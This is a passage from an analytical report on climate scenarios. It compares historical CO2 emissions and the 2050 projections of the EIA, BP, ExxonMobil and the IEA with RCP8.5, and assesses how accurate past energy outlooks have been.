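Comparisons of average growth are usually more reliable over a longer period and from a start year without a crisis or rebound. For the RCPs, 2005 is a natural start year because the pathways separate from then on. The end year should be recent enough to include new information, but very recent values may still change. Using the IEA's lower growth rate for 2025 would reduce average growth by 0.04 percentage points over 2005–2025, and by four times as much over a five-year period.

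The result of a comparison depends as much on which scenarios are included as on which years. Burgess and colleagues found that energy-related CO2 emissions grew more slowly from 2005 to 2017 than in 83% of the Fifth Assessment baselines and 73% of the SSP baselines, and ended near the low end of both ranges. They attribute the difference mainly to the economy growing more slowly than the scenarios projected.

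In the remaining baselines, emissions grew no faster than in the record. Hausfather and colleagues note that in the scenarios available when RCP8.5 appeared, total CO2 without climate policy could be as low as in RCP4.5, depending on the model and its social assumptions. Emissions below RCP8.5 are therefore not proof that climate policy caused the difference.

*An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (Pedersen et al., 2021) compared CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry since 1990 with four generations of scenarios, from the set prepared for the first IPCC report in 1990 to the RCPs and SSPs. Through 2017 and 2018, observed emissions were broadly consistent with the medium scenarios of each generation.

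This is consistent with papers that found emissions above the highest scenarios or near the bottom of the baselines, because growth varied a lot from decade to decade. Fossil CO2 emissions grew by 1.2% a year from 1990 to 2000, 2.7% from 2000 to 2010 and 1.2% from 2010 to 2018. Over the full 28 years, the fast and slow periods largely cancelled out, and emissions grew by 1.7% a year.

In 2007, a few years of fast emissions growth seemed to show that the scenarios were too low, but growth then slowed. It could speed up again, which is a reason for caution about concluding that the scenarios are now too high. But the gap with RCP8.5 has lasted for more than a decade and appears with several choices of start and end year, so it is better established than the overshoot that Raupach and colleagues measured over four years.

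### The projected fall in 2026

The Global Carbon Project projects that fossil CO2 emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, but its range runs from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so emissions may grow instead.

Oil accounts for the expected decline in fossil emissions. The war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted supply and raised prices, and the Global Carbon Project projects a 1.9% drop in oil emissions. Burning oil emitted about 12.5 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2024, so the drop would be around 0.24 billion tonnes, more than the expected fall of about 0.15 billion tonnes in total fossil emissions. If oil emissions had stayed flat, the total would have risen slightly because coal emissions are growing by 0.6%.

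Earlier oil shocks had similar effects, and growth later resumed. Fossil emissions dipped after 1973 and passed their previous peak in 1976. After 1979 they fell for three years in a row, by 4% in all, and took until 1985 to recover, so even a fall lasting several years can be temporary. *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, shows further declines after the collapse of the Soviet Union, during the financial crisis and in the pandemic. Emissions began to rise again after each one.

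Peters told the Global Carbon Project that a one-year drop in emissions is a peak only if structural change drives it. Some structural change is under way. CSIRO reports that wind, solar and electric vehicles will avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes of emissions in 2026, two-thirds of the growth that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. The remaining third would still raise emissions in a year without an oil shock.

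Peat fires and forest damage in Southeast Asia, linked to a strong El Niño, are likely to raise land-use emissions to 5.1 billion tonnes in 2026. Total CO2 emissions would then reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes, even though fossil CO2 emissions fall that year. An author can therefore accurately report either a decline or a record, depending on whether they include land use.

Whether observed emissions rise or fall in 2026 makes little difference to the comparison with RCP8.5. The scenario's fossil emissions rise by about 0.84 billion tonnes that year, so observed emissions would have to grow by 2.2% to keep the gap from widening. If observed emissions fall as projected, the gap grows from 7.4 to about 8.4 billion tonnes. At the top of the projected range, it would still reach about 8.0 billion.

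### Annual or cumulative emissions

These comparisons all use emissions in single years or their growth rates. Warming depends more closely on cumulative emissions, the total released over time, because CO2 builds up in the air. Hausfather explains that about half of the CO2 people emit remains there for at least a century. The concentration therefore behaves roughly like a running total of emissions, so it keeps rising at a steady rate if emissions stay flat.

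In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) compared total observed CO2 emissions from fossil fuels, industry and land use between 2005 and 2020 with each of the four RCPs. RCP8.5 matched the observed total to within 1%, while the next closest, RCP2.6, was 7.4% too low. Schwalm et al. therefore argued that RCP8.5 was still a good choice for near-term planning.

They then looked ahead to 2050, combining energy emissions from the IEA's Current Policies and Stated Policies scenarios with an estimate of future land-use emissions. RCP8.5 was again the best match among the four pathways. They concluded that it was useful for assessing physical climate risk up to mid-century, a period that matters for many infrastructure and property decisions. They also considered its emissions in 2100 still plausible, which is a separate and much stronger claim.

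Hausfather and Peters objected in *RCP8.5 is a problematic scenario for near-term emissions* (2020) that total emissions matched RCP8.5 because high land-use emissions made up for lower fossil emissions. Fossil emissions were already below RCP8.5, and the IEA's scenarios put them further below in later decades. Since fossil fuels cause most emissions, Hausfather and Peters considered RCP8.5 a poor guide to where emissions were heading.

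The historical figures support their explanation of why the totals match. Between 2005 and 2020, fossil emissions total 565 billion tonnes of CO2 in RCP8.5, almost 4% more than the 545 billion in the record. The totals can therefore agree within 1% only if observed land-use emissions are higher than in the scenario. In RCP8.5, land-use change emits close to 4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in this period. In the current record, the average is about 6 billion in the decade to 2015 and nearly 5 billion in the following decade.

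Burgess and colleagues objected that, for the years up to 2050, the match Schwalm and colleagues found with RCP8.5 depends on assuming substantially higher land-use emissions than in any of the SSPs. Without that assumption, the IEA's projections would fall further short of RCP8.5. Land-use emissions have since declined.

In *RCP8.5 is neither problematic nor misleading* (2020), Schwalm and colleagues defended their method by arguing that total cumulative CO2 is the right measure for physical climate risk, since the climate responds to CO2 whether it comes from a forest or a power plant. They are right on that point, and there is no reason to exclude land use when estimating how much the world had warmed by 2020. But the source of the CO2 matters for a projection, because land-use and fossil emissions have different causes and may not keep offsetting each other.

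The data are also too uncertain to establish agreement within 1%. The uncertainty in total emissions in 2025 is about 7.5%, at one standard deviation. Some of that error averages out over 16 years, but errors in land-use estimates tend to persist. RCP2.6, which assumes strong climate policy, also missed the historical total by about 7.5%. If such different pathways all come that close, a cumulative match over 16 years is weak evidence of which one the world is following.

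### Why cumulative totals hide a recent divergence

A cumulative total includes the years before two paths separated, so a new gap between them is at first small relative to the total. If the total starts earlier, the gap is smaller still in relative terms. The table compares the same fossil series over different periods, in billion tonnes of CO2.

| Period | Observed | RCP8.5 | Excess in RCP8.5 |
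|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 only | 39.1 | 46.5 | 19% |
| 2005–2025 | 735 | 789 | 7% |
| 2005–2020 | 545 | 565 | 4% |
| 1850–2025 | about 1,880 | about 1,940 | 3% |

The last row uses observed emissions for both series before 2005. The gap shrinks from 19% in the first row to 3% in the last, even though present-day emissions are the same in both. An analyst who looked only at the total since 1850 could easily conclude that RCP8.5 was closely tracking observed emissions.

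The divergence is also small when measured in atmospheric concentrations. Using a simple carbon-cycle model, Hausfather calculated that the air would contain about 8 parts per million more CO2 than today if total emissions had kept growing by 2.2% a year after 2013. That is less than 2% of the current concentration, even though yearly emissions would be almost 30% higher. A recent change in emissions is therefore hard to see in a graph of atmospheric CO2.

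The small cumulative gap still implies only a small difference in temperature so far. CSIRO gives the remaining carbon budget as 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C, each with a 50% chance of staying below the limit, so the extra half degree corresponds to about 885 billion tonnes. At that rate, the 55 billion tonnes by which RCP8.5 exceeds observed fossil emissions since 2005 would cause only about 0.03°C of warming, which hardly matters for a study of the climate in the 2020s.

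The difference matters more if the yearly gap persists. If, as an illustration, fossil emissions stayed at their 2025 level until 2050, RCP8.5's cumulative fossil emissions since 2005 would be about a third higher than the world's, an excess of roughly 570 billion tonnes. Under the same conversion, that excess corresponds to about 0.3°C of warming. RCP4.5's total would be within 1% of the world's.

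In that case, land use could not plausibly raise total emissions to the RCP8.5 level. From 2026 to 2050, it would have to emit around 20 billion tonnes a year more than it does in the scenario, which is several times what it emits today. Schwalm and colleagues needed a smaller contribution from land use because the IEA scenarios they used had higher fossil emissions. Their result for 2050 is therefore only as reliable as those energy projections and the land-use estimate added to them.

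Annual emissions are better for detecting a change in trend, and cumulative emissions are better for estimating its effect on warming. If a comparison reports both and lists fossil and land-use CO2 separately, readers can see whether the totals match because emissions from each source are similar or because errors cancel out.

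## Comparing the scenarios with the EIA, BP, ExxonMobil and IEA outlooks

In the EIA, BP, ExxonMobil and IEA outlooks, the world emits between 31 and 50 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels and industry in 2050, compared with 74 billion in RCP8.5. The outlooks' main cases range from 31 to 43 billion, and the 50 billion comes from the highest of the EIA's side cases.

### Who makes the outlooks and what they assume

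The EIA is the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy. The Reference case in its International Energy Outlook assumes that current laws and regulations stay in place, and side cases vary economic growth, oil prices and the cost of zero-carbon technology. The EIA presents the results as projections of what may happen under those assumptions, not as predictions. The projections run to 2050 and cover energy-related CO2 but not CO2 from industrial processes.

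The EIA's world figures are also the oldest of the four. Its web page *Outlook for future emissions* includes the agency's 2026 projections for the United States but still uses the 2023 edition for the rest of the world. That edition starts from 2022 emissions.

Oil-importing countries founded the IEA in 1974, after the first oil crisis, and it writes its World Energy Outlook mainly for governments. The newest edition appeared on 19 November 2026. Evans (2026), in the Carbon Brief article *IEA*, explains that the Current Policies Scenario in effect assumes that governments abandon all plans not yet in law. The Stated Policies Scenario adds firmly developed plans but does not assume that governments will meet their pledges. The table below leaves out a third scenario, which starts from a limit on warming.

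The first two scenarios differ in their assumptions about technology as well as policy. Raimi and colleagues describe the Current Policies Scenario as cautious about how fast new technologies will spread. The IEA dropped this scenario in 2020 and brought it back in 2025. Carbon Brief's *IEA*, on the 2025 edition, quotes a report that some US Republicans blamed the agency's projections of early peaks in oil and gas demand for discouraging investment in fossil fuels. The IEA takes no position on which scenario is more likely, and states in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* that none of them is a forecast.

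BP publishes its Energy Outlook partly to inform its own strategy. The latest edition, from September 2025, has two scenarios to 2050. BP designed the first, Current Trajectory, to capture the broad path the energy system is already on. It assumes stronger climate policy than a current-policies case, because it gives some weight to governments' aims and pledges as well as to existing laws. The second, Below 2°, explores a large cut in emissions.

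BP also counts emissions more broadly than the others. According to JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, BP's headline total combines CO2 from energy use, industrial processes and flaring with methane from energy production and emissions from the incomplete burning of traditional bioenergy.

ExxonMobil uses its Global Outlook, published in September 2026, for business planning and describes it as the company's "view of demand and supply" through 2050 (ExxonMobil, 2026). The outlook has one main projection and no alternative policy scenario, which makes it the closest of the four to a forecast. The projection starts from current trends in markets, technology and policy, but Raimi and colleagues found it unclear how much additional climate policy the company includes.

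### Emissions to 2050

The table gives CO2 emissions in billions of tonnes, ordered from highest to lowest in 2050. All columns except the last add 2 billion tonnes to the outlooks' figures for industrial processes, so that the outlooks cover the same sources as RCP8.5. The last column gives the 2050 figures before any adjustment. The SSP5-8.5 figures are from the version used in climate models, which also includes land use.

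| Scenario or outlook | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, with land use | 55 | 69 | 83 | 83.3 |
| RCP8.5 | 51 | 62 | 74 | 74.1 |
| EIA 2023, highest side case | ~41 | ~46 | 50 | 47.9 |
| EIA 2023, Reference | ~39 | ~41 | 43 | 41.0 |
| IEA 2025, Current Policies | nearly 40 | about 40 | 40 | 37.8 |
| EIA 2023, lowest side case | ~38 | ~37 | 37 | 35.1 |
| ExxonMobil 2026 | ~37 | ~35 | 32 | 30 |
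| IEA 2025, Stated Policies | ~37 | ~34 | 32 | 29.6 |
| BP 2025, Current Trajectory | ~38 | ~35 | 31 | 28.9 |

The unadjusted figures for BP and the IEA come from Raimi and colleagues, who separated CO2 from methane in BP's figures. The IEA rows use the 2025 edition, but Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little in 2026.

A "~" marks a value estimated by drawing a straight line from recent emissions to the 2050 projection. BP's line starts in 2030 because emissions in Current Trajectory stay roughly flat until then. These estimates are probably too low for some outlooks, since nearly all the scenarios that Raimi and colleagues examined peak between 2030 and 2035. If emissions in the Stated Policies Scenario stayed at their 2025 level until 2040, the 2040 estimate, which is 27 billion tonnes below RCP8.5, would rise by about 4 billion tonnes.

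The adjustment for BP may be slightly too large, and the adjusted value could be a billion tonnes or more too high. Industrial Info Resources (2025) reported that Current Trajectory ends at just over 30 billion tonnes in 2050. If that is BP's broad total, subtracting 28.9 billion tonnes of CO2 leaves only just over 1 billion tonnes for both process emissions and methane.

Even the highest EIA side case reaches only about 50 billion tonnes in 2050, 24 billion below RCP8.5. Emissions in RCP8.5 pass 50 billion tonnes around 2029. They grow by almost 2% a year from 2025, compared with about 1% a year between 2022 and 2050 in the EIA case. The gap with SSP5-8.5 is larger. If land use accounted for as much as 5 billion tonnes of that scenario's total in 2050, its remaining emissions would be 28 billion tonnes above the EIA's highest case.

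The IEA's Current Policies Scenario is a better high benchmark than the EIA side case because it is more recent and has an explicit policy assumption. Its 2050 emissions are 34 billion tonnes below those in RCP8.5. In the IEA's *Expanding the world we know*, from the 2025 edition, energy-related emissions approach 40 billion tonnes in the early 2030s and stay near that level until 2050. Emissions fall in advanced economies and, after 2030, in China, but rise elsewhere.

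The lower of the two totals for 2024 in Raimi and colleagues' tables, 35.5 billion tonnes, is probably the right one to compare with 2050. The IEA describes a slight rise to about 40 billion tonnes, which matches the 37.8 billion in the tables if the IEA's figure includes about 2 billion tonnes from industrial processes. Fossil fuel use in the scenario grows by 6%, as do emissions if measured from the lower total.

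The choice of starting value also affects other published percentages. Raimi and colleagues write that emissions in the Stated Policies Scenario fall by 6% by 2050, but the values in their tables imply a fall of 17% from the lower starting value or 22% from the higher one.

Raimi and colleagues note that coal use could turn out higher than all the outlooks project, since China and India are adding coal plants faster than they retire them. In the Current Policies Scenario, coal use falls by 22% between 2024 and 2050. If it stayed at its 2024 level and displaced no other fuel, emissions in 2050 would be roughly 4 billion tonnes higher, which would close only about a ninth of the gap with RCP8.5.

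Emissions in the IEA's Current Policies Scenario are nearly flat, so the difference in warming between it and RCP8.5 would still be only about 0.3°C by 2050, as in the earlier illustration with constant emissions.

### Why the outlooks differ

The two IEA scenarios show how much policy and technology assumptions can matter. Both have a world population of 9.57 billion in 2050 and the same GDP, so population and economic growth explain none of the 8-billion-tonne difference in their emissions. About half of the difference comes from higher energy use in the Current Policies Scenario, and the other half from that scenario's higher CO2 emissions per unit of energy.

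In the Current Policies Scenario, electric vehicle sales stall in regions without strong policy support but keep growing in China and Europe. Solar power additions average 540 gigawatts a year until 2035, about the same as in 2024, because grids have trouble absorbing more. Oil demand reaches 113 million barrels a day in 2050. By then, China's coal use falls 36%, compared with 60% in the Stated Policies Scenario.

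Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) reports that power demand grows by around 40% by 2035 in both scenarios. The more important differences are how much of the new electricity comes from coal and gas and how much oil it replaces.

Emissions differ across the EIA's cases mainly because the amount of energy used differs. World energy use in 2050 ranges from 739 to 999 QBtu, with 855 in the Reference case. Emissions are about 48 million tonnes of CO2 per QBtu in the Reference case and at both ends of the range, assuming that the cases with the most and least energy use also have the most and least emissions. This is down from 56 in 2022, so energy is somewhat cleaner in all three cases.

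The EIA's Reference case is above the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, probably in part because the EIA's edition is older. Modellers have since become much more optimistic about solar power. Between the 2022 and 2025 editions, the IEA raised its projection of China's solar generation in 2050 by 157% in the Stated Policies Scenario. The Institute of Energy Economics, Japan (IEEJ) raised the equivalent figure in its Reference scenario by 403%. But the IEA cut its projection of North American wind power in 2050 by 45% between the same two editions, after the US government withdrew support for renewables.

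Fuel use alone can be a poor guide to emissions. In Raimi and colleagues' harmonised data for 2050, ExxonMobil's 2025 outlook projects more fossil fuel use than the Stated Policies Scenario but lower emissions.

| 2025 editions, values for 2050 | Coal | Liquids | Gas | Total | Net CO2 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, Current Policies | 131 | 214 | 184 | 529 | 37.8 |
| IEA, Stated Policies | 91 | 183 | 153 | 427 | 29.6 |
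| ExxonMobil | 101 | 209 | 174 | 484 | 26.8 |
| BP, Current Trajectory | 97 | 157 | 164 | 418 | 28.9 |

Carbon capture is one reason, because the emissions are net of captured CO2. ExxonMobil's 2025 edition projected 3.1 billion tonnes of capture in 2050. Without that capture, its emissions would be about 30 billion tonnes, slightly above those in the Stated Policies Scenario. Biofuels, which the table counts as liquids, and oil that becomes plastic instead of fuel probably account for some of the remaining difference.

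Raimi and colleagues appear to have swapped the energy totals for BP's two scenarios in their summary table, which makes the energy in Current Trajectory look far more carbon-intensive than it is. The fuel-by-fuel table is the better source for anyone repeating this calculation for BP.

The projections do not differ in any obvious way according to the interests of the companies and agencies that produced them. The highest recent projection comes from the IEA, not an oil company. Raimi and colleagues also include the oil exporters' group OPEC, which published no CO2 figures in 2025. OPEC projects more oil use in 2050 than the IEA's Current Policies Scenario but less coal and gas, and its total for the three fuels is lower, at 508 QBtu. The emissions implied by its outlook would therefore probably be lower too.

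Reference scenarios with CO2 figures in the same dataset have 2050 emissions of 26.8 to 37.8 billion tonnes, excluding industrial processes. Those from Equinor, TotalEnergies and the IEEJ all fall within that range, so comparing RCP8.5 with only the four outlooks does not leave out a much higher recent projection from these other organisations.

### Before and after the Hormuz shock

The EIA's 2023 outlook and the 2025 outlooks from BP and the IEA all predate the Hormuz oil and gas shock of 2026. Raimi and colleagues published their comparison in April 2026, but they warn that the outlooks in it do not reflect the war in Iran. Only the 2026 outlooks from ExxonMobil and the IEA came later.

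ExxonMobil raised its projection of global carbon emissions in 2050 to 30 billion tonnes, up from 27 billion a year earlier, according to *Exxon повысил прогноз по выбросам углерода к 2050 году* (2026), a report by the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ. Dang (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Exxon Raises 2050 Global Emissions Forecast, Sees Slower Coal Decline*, that the company now expects coal burning to decline more slowly.

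ExxonMobil also cut its projection of CO2 captured in 2050 from 3.1 to 2 billion tonnes. This accounts for about 1.1 billion tonnes of the increase if the emissions figure is net of capture, as in Raimi and colleagues' tables. A smaller projected decline in coal use could explain most of the rest. The company now expects the world to use 30% less coal in 2050 than today, compared with about 40% less in the 2025 edition, and a tenth of today's coal use emits roughly 1.6 billion tonnes of CO2 a year.

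These changes reduce the gap between ExxonMobil's projection and RCP8.5 in 2050 from about 45 to 42 billion tonnes. Closing the gap would take many more revisions of that size, all in the same direction. The timing does not show that the Hormuz shock caused the revision, since coal use and carbon capture depend on many other things.

The IEA changed its main scenarios only slightly, even though it calls the crisis the largest energy shock in history. The 2026 edition adds a case in which governments respond more strongly and oil and gas use declines more steeply. Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, told Evans that the crisis is "turbocharging" electrification. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, is more cautious, pointing out that fossil fuel demand falls only incrementally in four of the five futures the IEA examined.

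An oil shock can raise or lower emissions over the longer term. High prices encourage people to save energy and buy electric cars, but countries that can't get gas may burn more coal. Raimi and colleagues expect the effect to depend heavily on policy. They compare the possible response with the investments in efficiency and alternative fuels that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s.

Reuters' *BP Pushes Oil Demand Peak to 2030* reports that, before the shock, BP had already delayed its projected peak in oil demand by five years, citing slower efficiency gains and weaker efforts to cut carbon. BP's next outlook may therefore combine two opposing revisions, one for these weaker trends before 2026 and another for the effect of high prices.

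### How the picture has changed since 2020

Hausfather and Peters described the growing gap between the IEA's projections and RCP8.5 in their 2020 reply to Schwalm and colleagues. Burgess and colleagues found a similar divergence using the 2019 editions of the outlooks.

The IEA's 2019 outlook ran only to 2040. It projected energy-related emissions for that year, excluding industrial processes, of about 41 billion tonnes under Current Policies and 36 billion under Stated Policies. Removing about 2 billion tonnes of process emissions from RCP8.5 leaves almost 60 billion tonnes in 2040, which is 18 billion more than the higher IEA scenario.

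On the same basis, the 2025 edition puts emissions at about 38 billion tonnes in 2040 under Current Policies, so the gap with RCP8.5 has widened to about 22 billion tonnes. In the 2019 edition's Stated Policies Scenario, emissions were still rising slowly in 2040, but in the 2025 edition's version they fall well below today's level by 2050. According to the 2026 edition, global CO2 emissions might have peaked in 2025.

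Projected warming has changed less. In a separate 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters wrote that current policies put the world on course for around 3°C of warming by the end of the century. The IEA's 2025 edition projects 2.9°C under Current Policies and 2.5°C under Stated Policies. The Stated Policies figure was 2.4°C a year earlier, and the 2026 edition projects at least 2.4°C. Emissions below the 2019 projections have therefore strengthened Hausfather and Peters' case against using RCP8.5 as a reference for current policies, but they have not made the expected warming small.

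The recent upward revisions do not undo that change. ExxonMobil's new projection is still below its estimate of today's emissions, and the IEA's Current Policies Scenario is roughly flat. In RCP8.5, by contrast, yearly emissions start from a higher level in 2025 and rise by more than half by 2050.

### After 2050

The four outlooks end in 2050, but roughly three-quarters of RCP8.5's emissions between 2026 and 2100 come after that year. Its yearly emissions from fossil fuels and industry rise from 74 billion tonnes in 2050 to about 105 billion in 2100.

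The IEA's warming figures for 2100 require an assumption about how emissions develop after its energy projections end, as well as estimates for gases and sectors outside the energy system, such as methane from farming. The 2.9°C for the Current Policies Scenario therefore depends partly on the IEA's energy model and partly on how the agency extends it.

In its 2024 outlook, BP warned that readers cannot directly infer warming in 2100 from its scenarios, because they end in 2050 and leave out some gases and sectors. It suggested inferring warming indirectly, by comparing the scenarios' cumulative emissions from 2015 to 2050 with those in groups of IPCC scenarios, then using the IPCC scenarios for the rest of the century. This can show which groups BP's scenarios resemble up to 2050, but not whether those groups' assumptions about later years are realistic.

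Some energy researchers do project emissions to 2100. *Rhodium Climate Outlook 2026* (Mobir, Movalia and colleagues, 2026) models a range of outcomes, with uncertainty in population, economic growth, fuel prices and the cost of clean technology. It also estimates how policy is likely to evolve, based on what has led countries to adopt it in the past. These projections can be compared with RCP8.5 in 2100, but the comparison depends on whether the past relationships behind them hold for another 75 years.

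If the world followed any of the EIA, BP, ExxonMobil or IEA outlooks, yearly emissions in mid-century would be at least 24 billion tonnes below RCP8.5. Emissions would then have to grow much faster than in any of these outlooks to reach the scenario's later levels.

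## Checking how accurate past energy outlooks have been

An energy outlook is a useful check on RCP8.5 only if the outlook's error is likely to be smaller than the gap between it and RCP8.5. Projections of world energy use and CO2 emissions made up to 17 years ahead have mostly been within about 10% of the outcome. Errors for individual fuels and countries have been much larger, but many cancelled out in the world total.

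### What the evaluations found

The EIA's *Comparisons With Other Forecasts, and Performance of Past IEO Forecasts* (2005) covers ten editions of the agency's international outlook, published between 1990 and 1999. All ten overestimated world energy use in 2000, but none by more than 5%.

Coal was the exception, as the 1990 edition overestimated world coal use in 2000 by 30%, mainly because the EIA did not foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union. It projected that the Soviet countries would burn 1,132 million short tons of coal in 2000, but they burned 405 million. The same edition put China's total energy use in 1995 13% too low, which offset part of the Soviet error.

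The IEA's projections from that period show a similar pattern. Its outlooks from 1994 to 2004 projected, on average, that energy-related CO2 emissions would grow by 44% between 1994 and 2010. They grew by 47%, so the average projection for 2010 was 2% too low. The IEA projected growth of 84% for China, but emissions there tripled. For the mostly rich members of the OECD, it projected 19%, about twice the actual growth. The average also makes the projections look somewhat more accurate than they were, because the later editions already included data for much of the period.

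In pv magazine, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University summarise a study of all the IEA's World Energy Outlooks from 1993 to 2022. Projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but projections of solar power were far too low.

The EIA has checked its projections for the United States more often than those for the world. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Evaluation, 2005* (2006) found an average absolute error of 3.0% for CO2 emissions, and fewer than 30% of those projections were too high. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) found the opposite bias in later years, as the agency kept projecting growth in US energy use, which had been roughly flat since the mid-2000s. Raising these later projections to correct for the earlier bias would have made them less accurate.

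BP's past editions are harder to evaluate because most comparisons cover how BP revised its projections rather than how accurate they were. According to Carbon Brief's *How the BP Energy Outlook has changed after Paris*, BP's 2016 edition projected that emissions would rise by 23% between 2015 and 2035, compared with 25% in the previous edition. At a steady rate, emissions would have risen by about 11% by 2025. Fossil CO2 emissions actually rose by 10% over that period.

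### A worked example

The EIA's *International Energy Outlook 2011* was published in 2011, the same year as RCP8.5. In its Reference case, energy-related CO2 emissions rise from 30.2 billion tonnes in 2008 to 35.2 billion in 2020 and 43.2 billion in 2035. Linear interpolation gives 37.9 billion tonnes in 2025. Adding 2 billion for industrial processes, as in the earlier comparisons, brings the total to 39.9 billion, 0.8 billion more than the world emitted.

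An older edition, EIA (2008), was less accurate. It started from 2005 data and projected 34.3 billion tonnes in 2015 and 42.3 billion in 2030. The table compares both editions with RCP8.5, in billion tonnes of CO2, again with 2 billion added to the EIA's figures.

| | 2020 | Error | 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 35.2 | – | 39.1 | – |
| EIA, 2011 edition | 37.2 | 6% | 39.9 | 2% |
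| EIA, 2008 edition | 39.0 | 11% | 41.6 | 6% |
| RCP8.5 | 42.3 | 20% | 46.5 | 19% |

Both EIA projections look worse in 2020 because of the pandemic. By 2025, RCP8.5's error was three times that of the 2008 edition and about nine times that of the 2011 edition.

The second ratio is unreliable because a 2% error is smaller than the differences between emissions records. World Nuclear News' *Energy-related emissions continue to rise* reported that the EIA put 2008 emissions at 30.2 billion tonnes, while the IEA put them at 29.3 billion. Measured against the IEA's total for 2025 instead of the Global Carbon Budget's, the 2011 edition is 4% too high and RCP8.5 is 21% too high.

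The 2011 edition was also roughly right about coal. It projected that coal emissions would grow by 1.5% a year from 13.0 billion tonnes in 2008, which gives 16.7 billion in 2025, compared with roughly 16 billion tonnes today.

In this comparison, the EIA did not have the advantage of knowing about later climate policy. Its 2011 Reference case kept to existing laws as far as possible and left out the emissions goals countries had submitted around the Copenhagen and Cancun climate conferences.

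### Recurring errors

Forecasters have underestimated solar and wind for decades. Even in the IEA's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, solar installations peak at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040. The world installed 593 gigawatts in 2024 alone, according to Lopez, Keiner and Breyer. One cause is that modellers expected equipment to stay expensive. A review of 40 studies and 150 long-term scenarios, described in pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025), found that projected costs of renewable technologies were consistently too high.

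Policy assumptions added to the error. The EIA assumes that tax credits for wind and solar will end on the date set in law, but Congress has extended them several times.

If solar and wind replace fossil fuels, underestimating them makes projected emissions too high, but the effect was small while they supplied little energy. *Don't believe the oil companies' phoney forecasts*, by Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, reports that ExxonMobil's 2005 outlook had wind and solar reaching 1% of world energy production by 2030. They reached it in 2012, 18 years earlier, but 1% of the world's energy can displace only about 1% of its emissions.

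The same percentage error in forecasting wind and solar would matter more today because they supplied nearly 15% of world electricity in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2000, according to Raimi and colleagues. Forecasters may not keep erring in the same direction. In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast of renewable capacity growth for 2025–2030 by 5%, mainly because it expected less solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

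Errors in coal projections have gone both ways. The climate policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr., who examined the LUT data, notes in *Hits and Misses* that the IEA's outlooks from 2006 to 2008 projected a massive increase in coal power. Researchers were developing the RCPs in the same years. The IEA had cut its coal projection substantially by 2010, a year before the RCP8.5 paper appeared.

The IEA made another large cut to its coal projections in its 2020–2022 editions, but it reports that global coal consumption reached a record in 2024. In the United States, coal use fell faster than the EIA had projected because cheap shale gas replaced it in power plants.

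**Economic growth.** An error in projected GDP causes a nearly proportional error in projected emissions. If GDP turns out 10% lower than projected and emissions per dollar are as projected, emissions are also 10% lower. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) makes the general point that errors in economic forecasts carry over into the energy scenarios that use them.

The EIA partly blames its overestimates of US energy use on slower growth after the 2008 financial crisis. But the world economy grew by 79% between 1994 and 2010, faster than the average of 65% projected in the IEA's outlooks from 1994 to 2004. China explains much of the difference. China's CO2 emissions per dollar of GDP fell by 35%, close to the projected 30%, so the IEA misjudged the country's emissions mainly because it underestimated its economic growth.

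A projection that assumes current laws stay unchanged leaves out any later law that saves energy. The EIA therefore expects its US Reference case to overestimate energy use per dollar of GDP more often than not. The overestimate counts as an error only when someone uses the projection as a forecast.

In recent years, most errors in energy outlooks have made projected emissions too high. If this continues, actual emissions will be further below RCP8.5 than the outlooks project. But this pattern may not be reliable, because outlooks underestimated the growth of China's emissions before 2010.

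### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Forecasters use much of the same data on energy, population and economic growth. The EIA, for instance, takes the GDP and oil price projections for its US outlook from outside sources. When a shared input is wrong, every outlook that uses it is wrong in the same direction. Averaging the outlooks therefore improves accuracy less than it would if the forecasters worked independently and their errors tended to cancel out.

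A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that *n* outlooks each have a typical error of *σ*, and that the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*. The typical error of their average is then

σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging four outlooks that each have a typical error of 10% reduces the typical error to 5% if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration, the average has a typical error of 8.8%, and adding more such outlooks can never reduce it below 8.4%.

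Several forecasters underestimated how fast China's energy demand would grow during its boom in the early 2000s. In the EIA's 2005 comparison, the IEA projected that demand would grow by 3.4% a year from 2002 to 2010, and the consultancy Petroleum Economics projected 4.0%. The EIA projected 6.8%, but it had finished its work later and had seen the surge of 2003 and 2004. Its previous edition had also been far too low. The earlier projections roughly agreed because nobody had the new data yet. By 2010, China's energy use had already reached the level that the IEA's 2004 outlook projected for 2030.

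Forecasters also read each other's work. The EIA compared its projections with those of the IEA and two consultancies by region and fuel. Forecasters may check a result for mistakes more carefully when it is far from everyone else's. This could make outlooks more similar without making them more accurate, although it is unclear how strong the effect is.

The outlooks' agreement that emissions will stay far below RCP8.5 is therefore worth more than one outlook, but less than four independent ones.

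### Do forecasters' interests show in the errors?

Oil companies have an interest in high future demand for oil and gas. *BP's Energy Outlook Is Undermined by Its Advocacy Use*, an article reposted by the consultancy DNV, found that BP had consistently raised its projections for renewables and lowered those for gas over seven editions of its outlook. It also credited BP with showing its revisions more openly than most forecasters.

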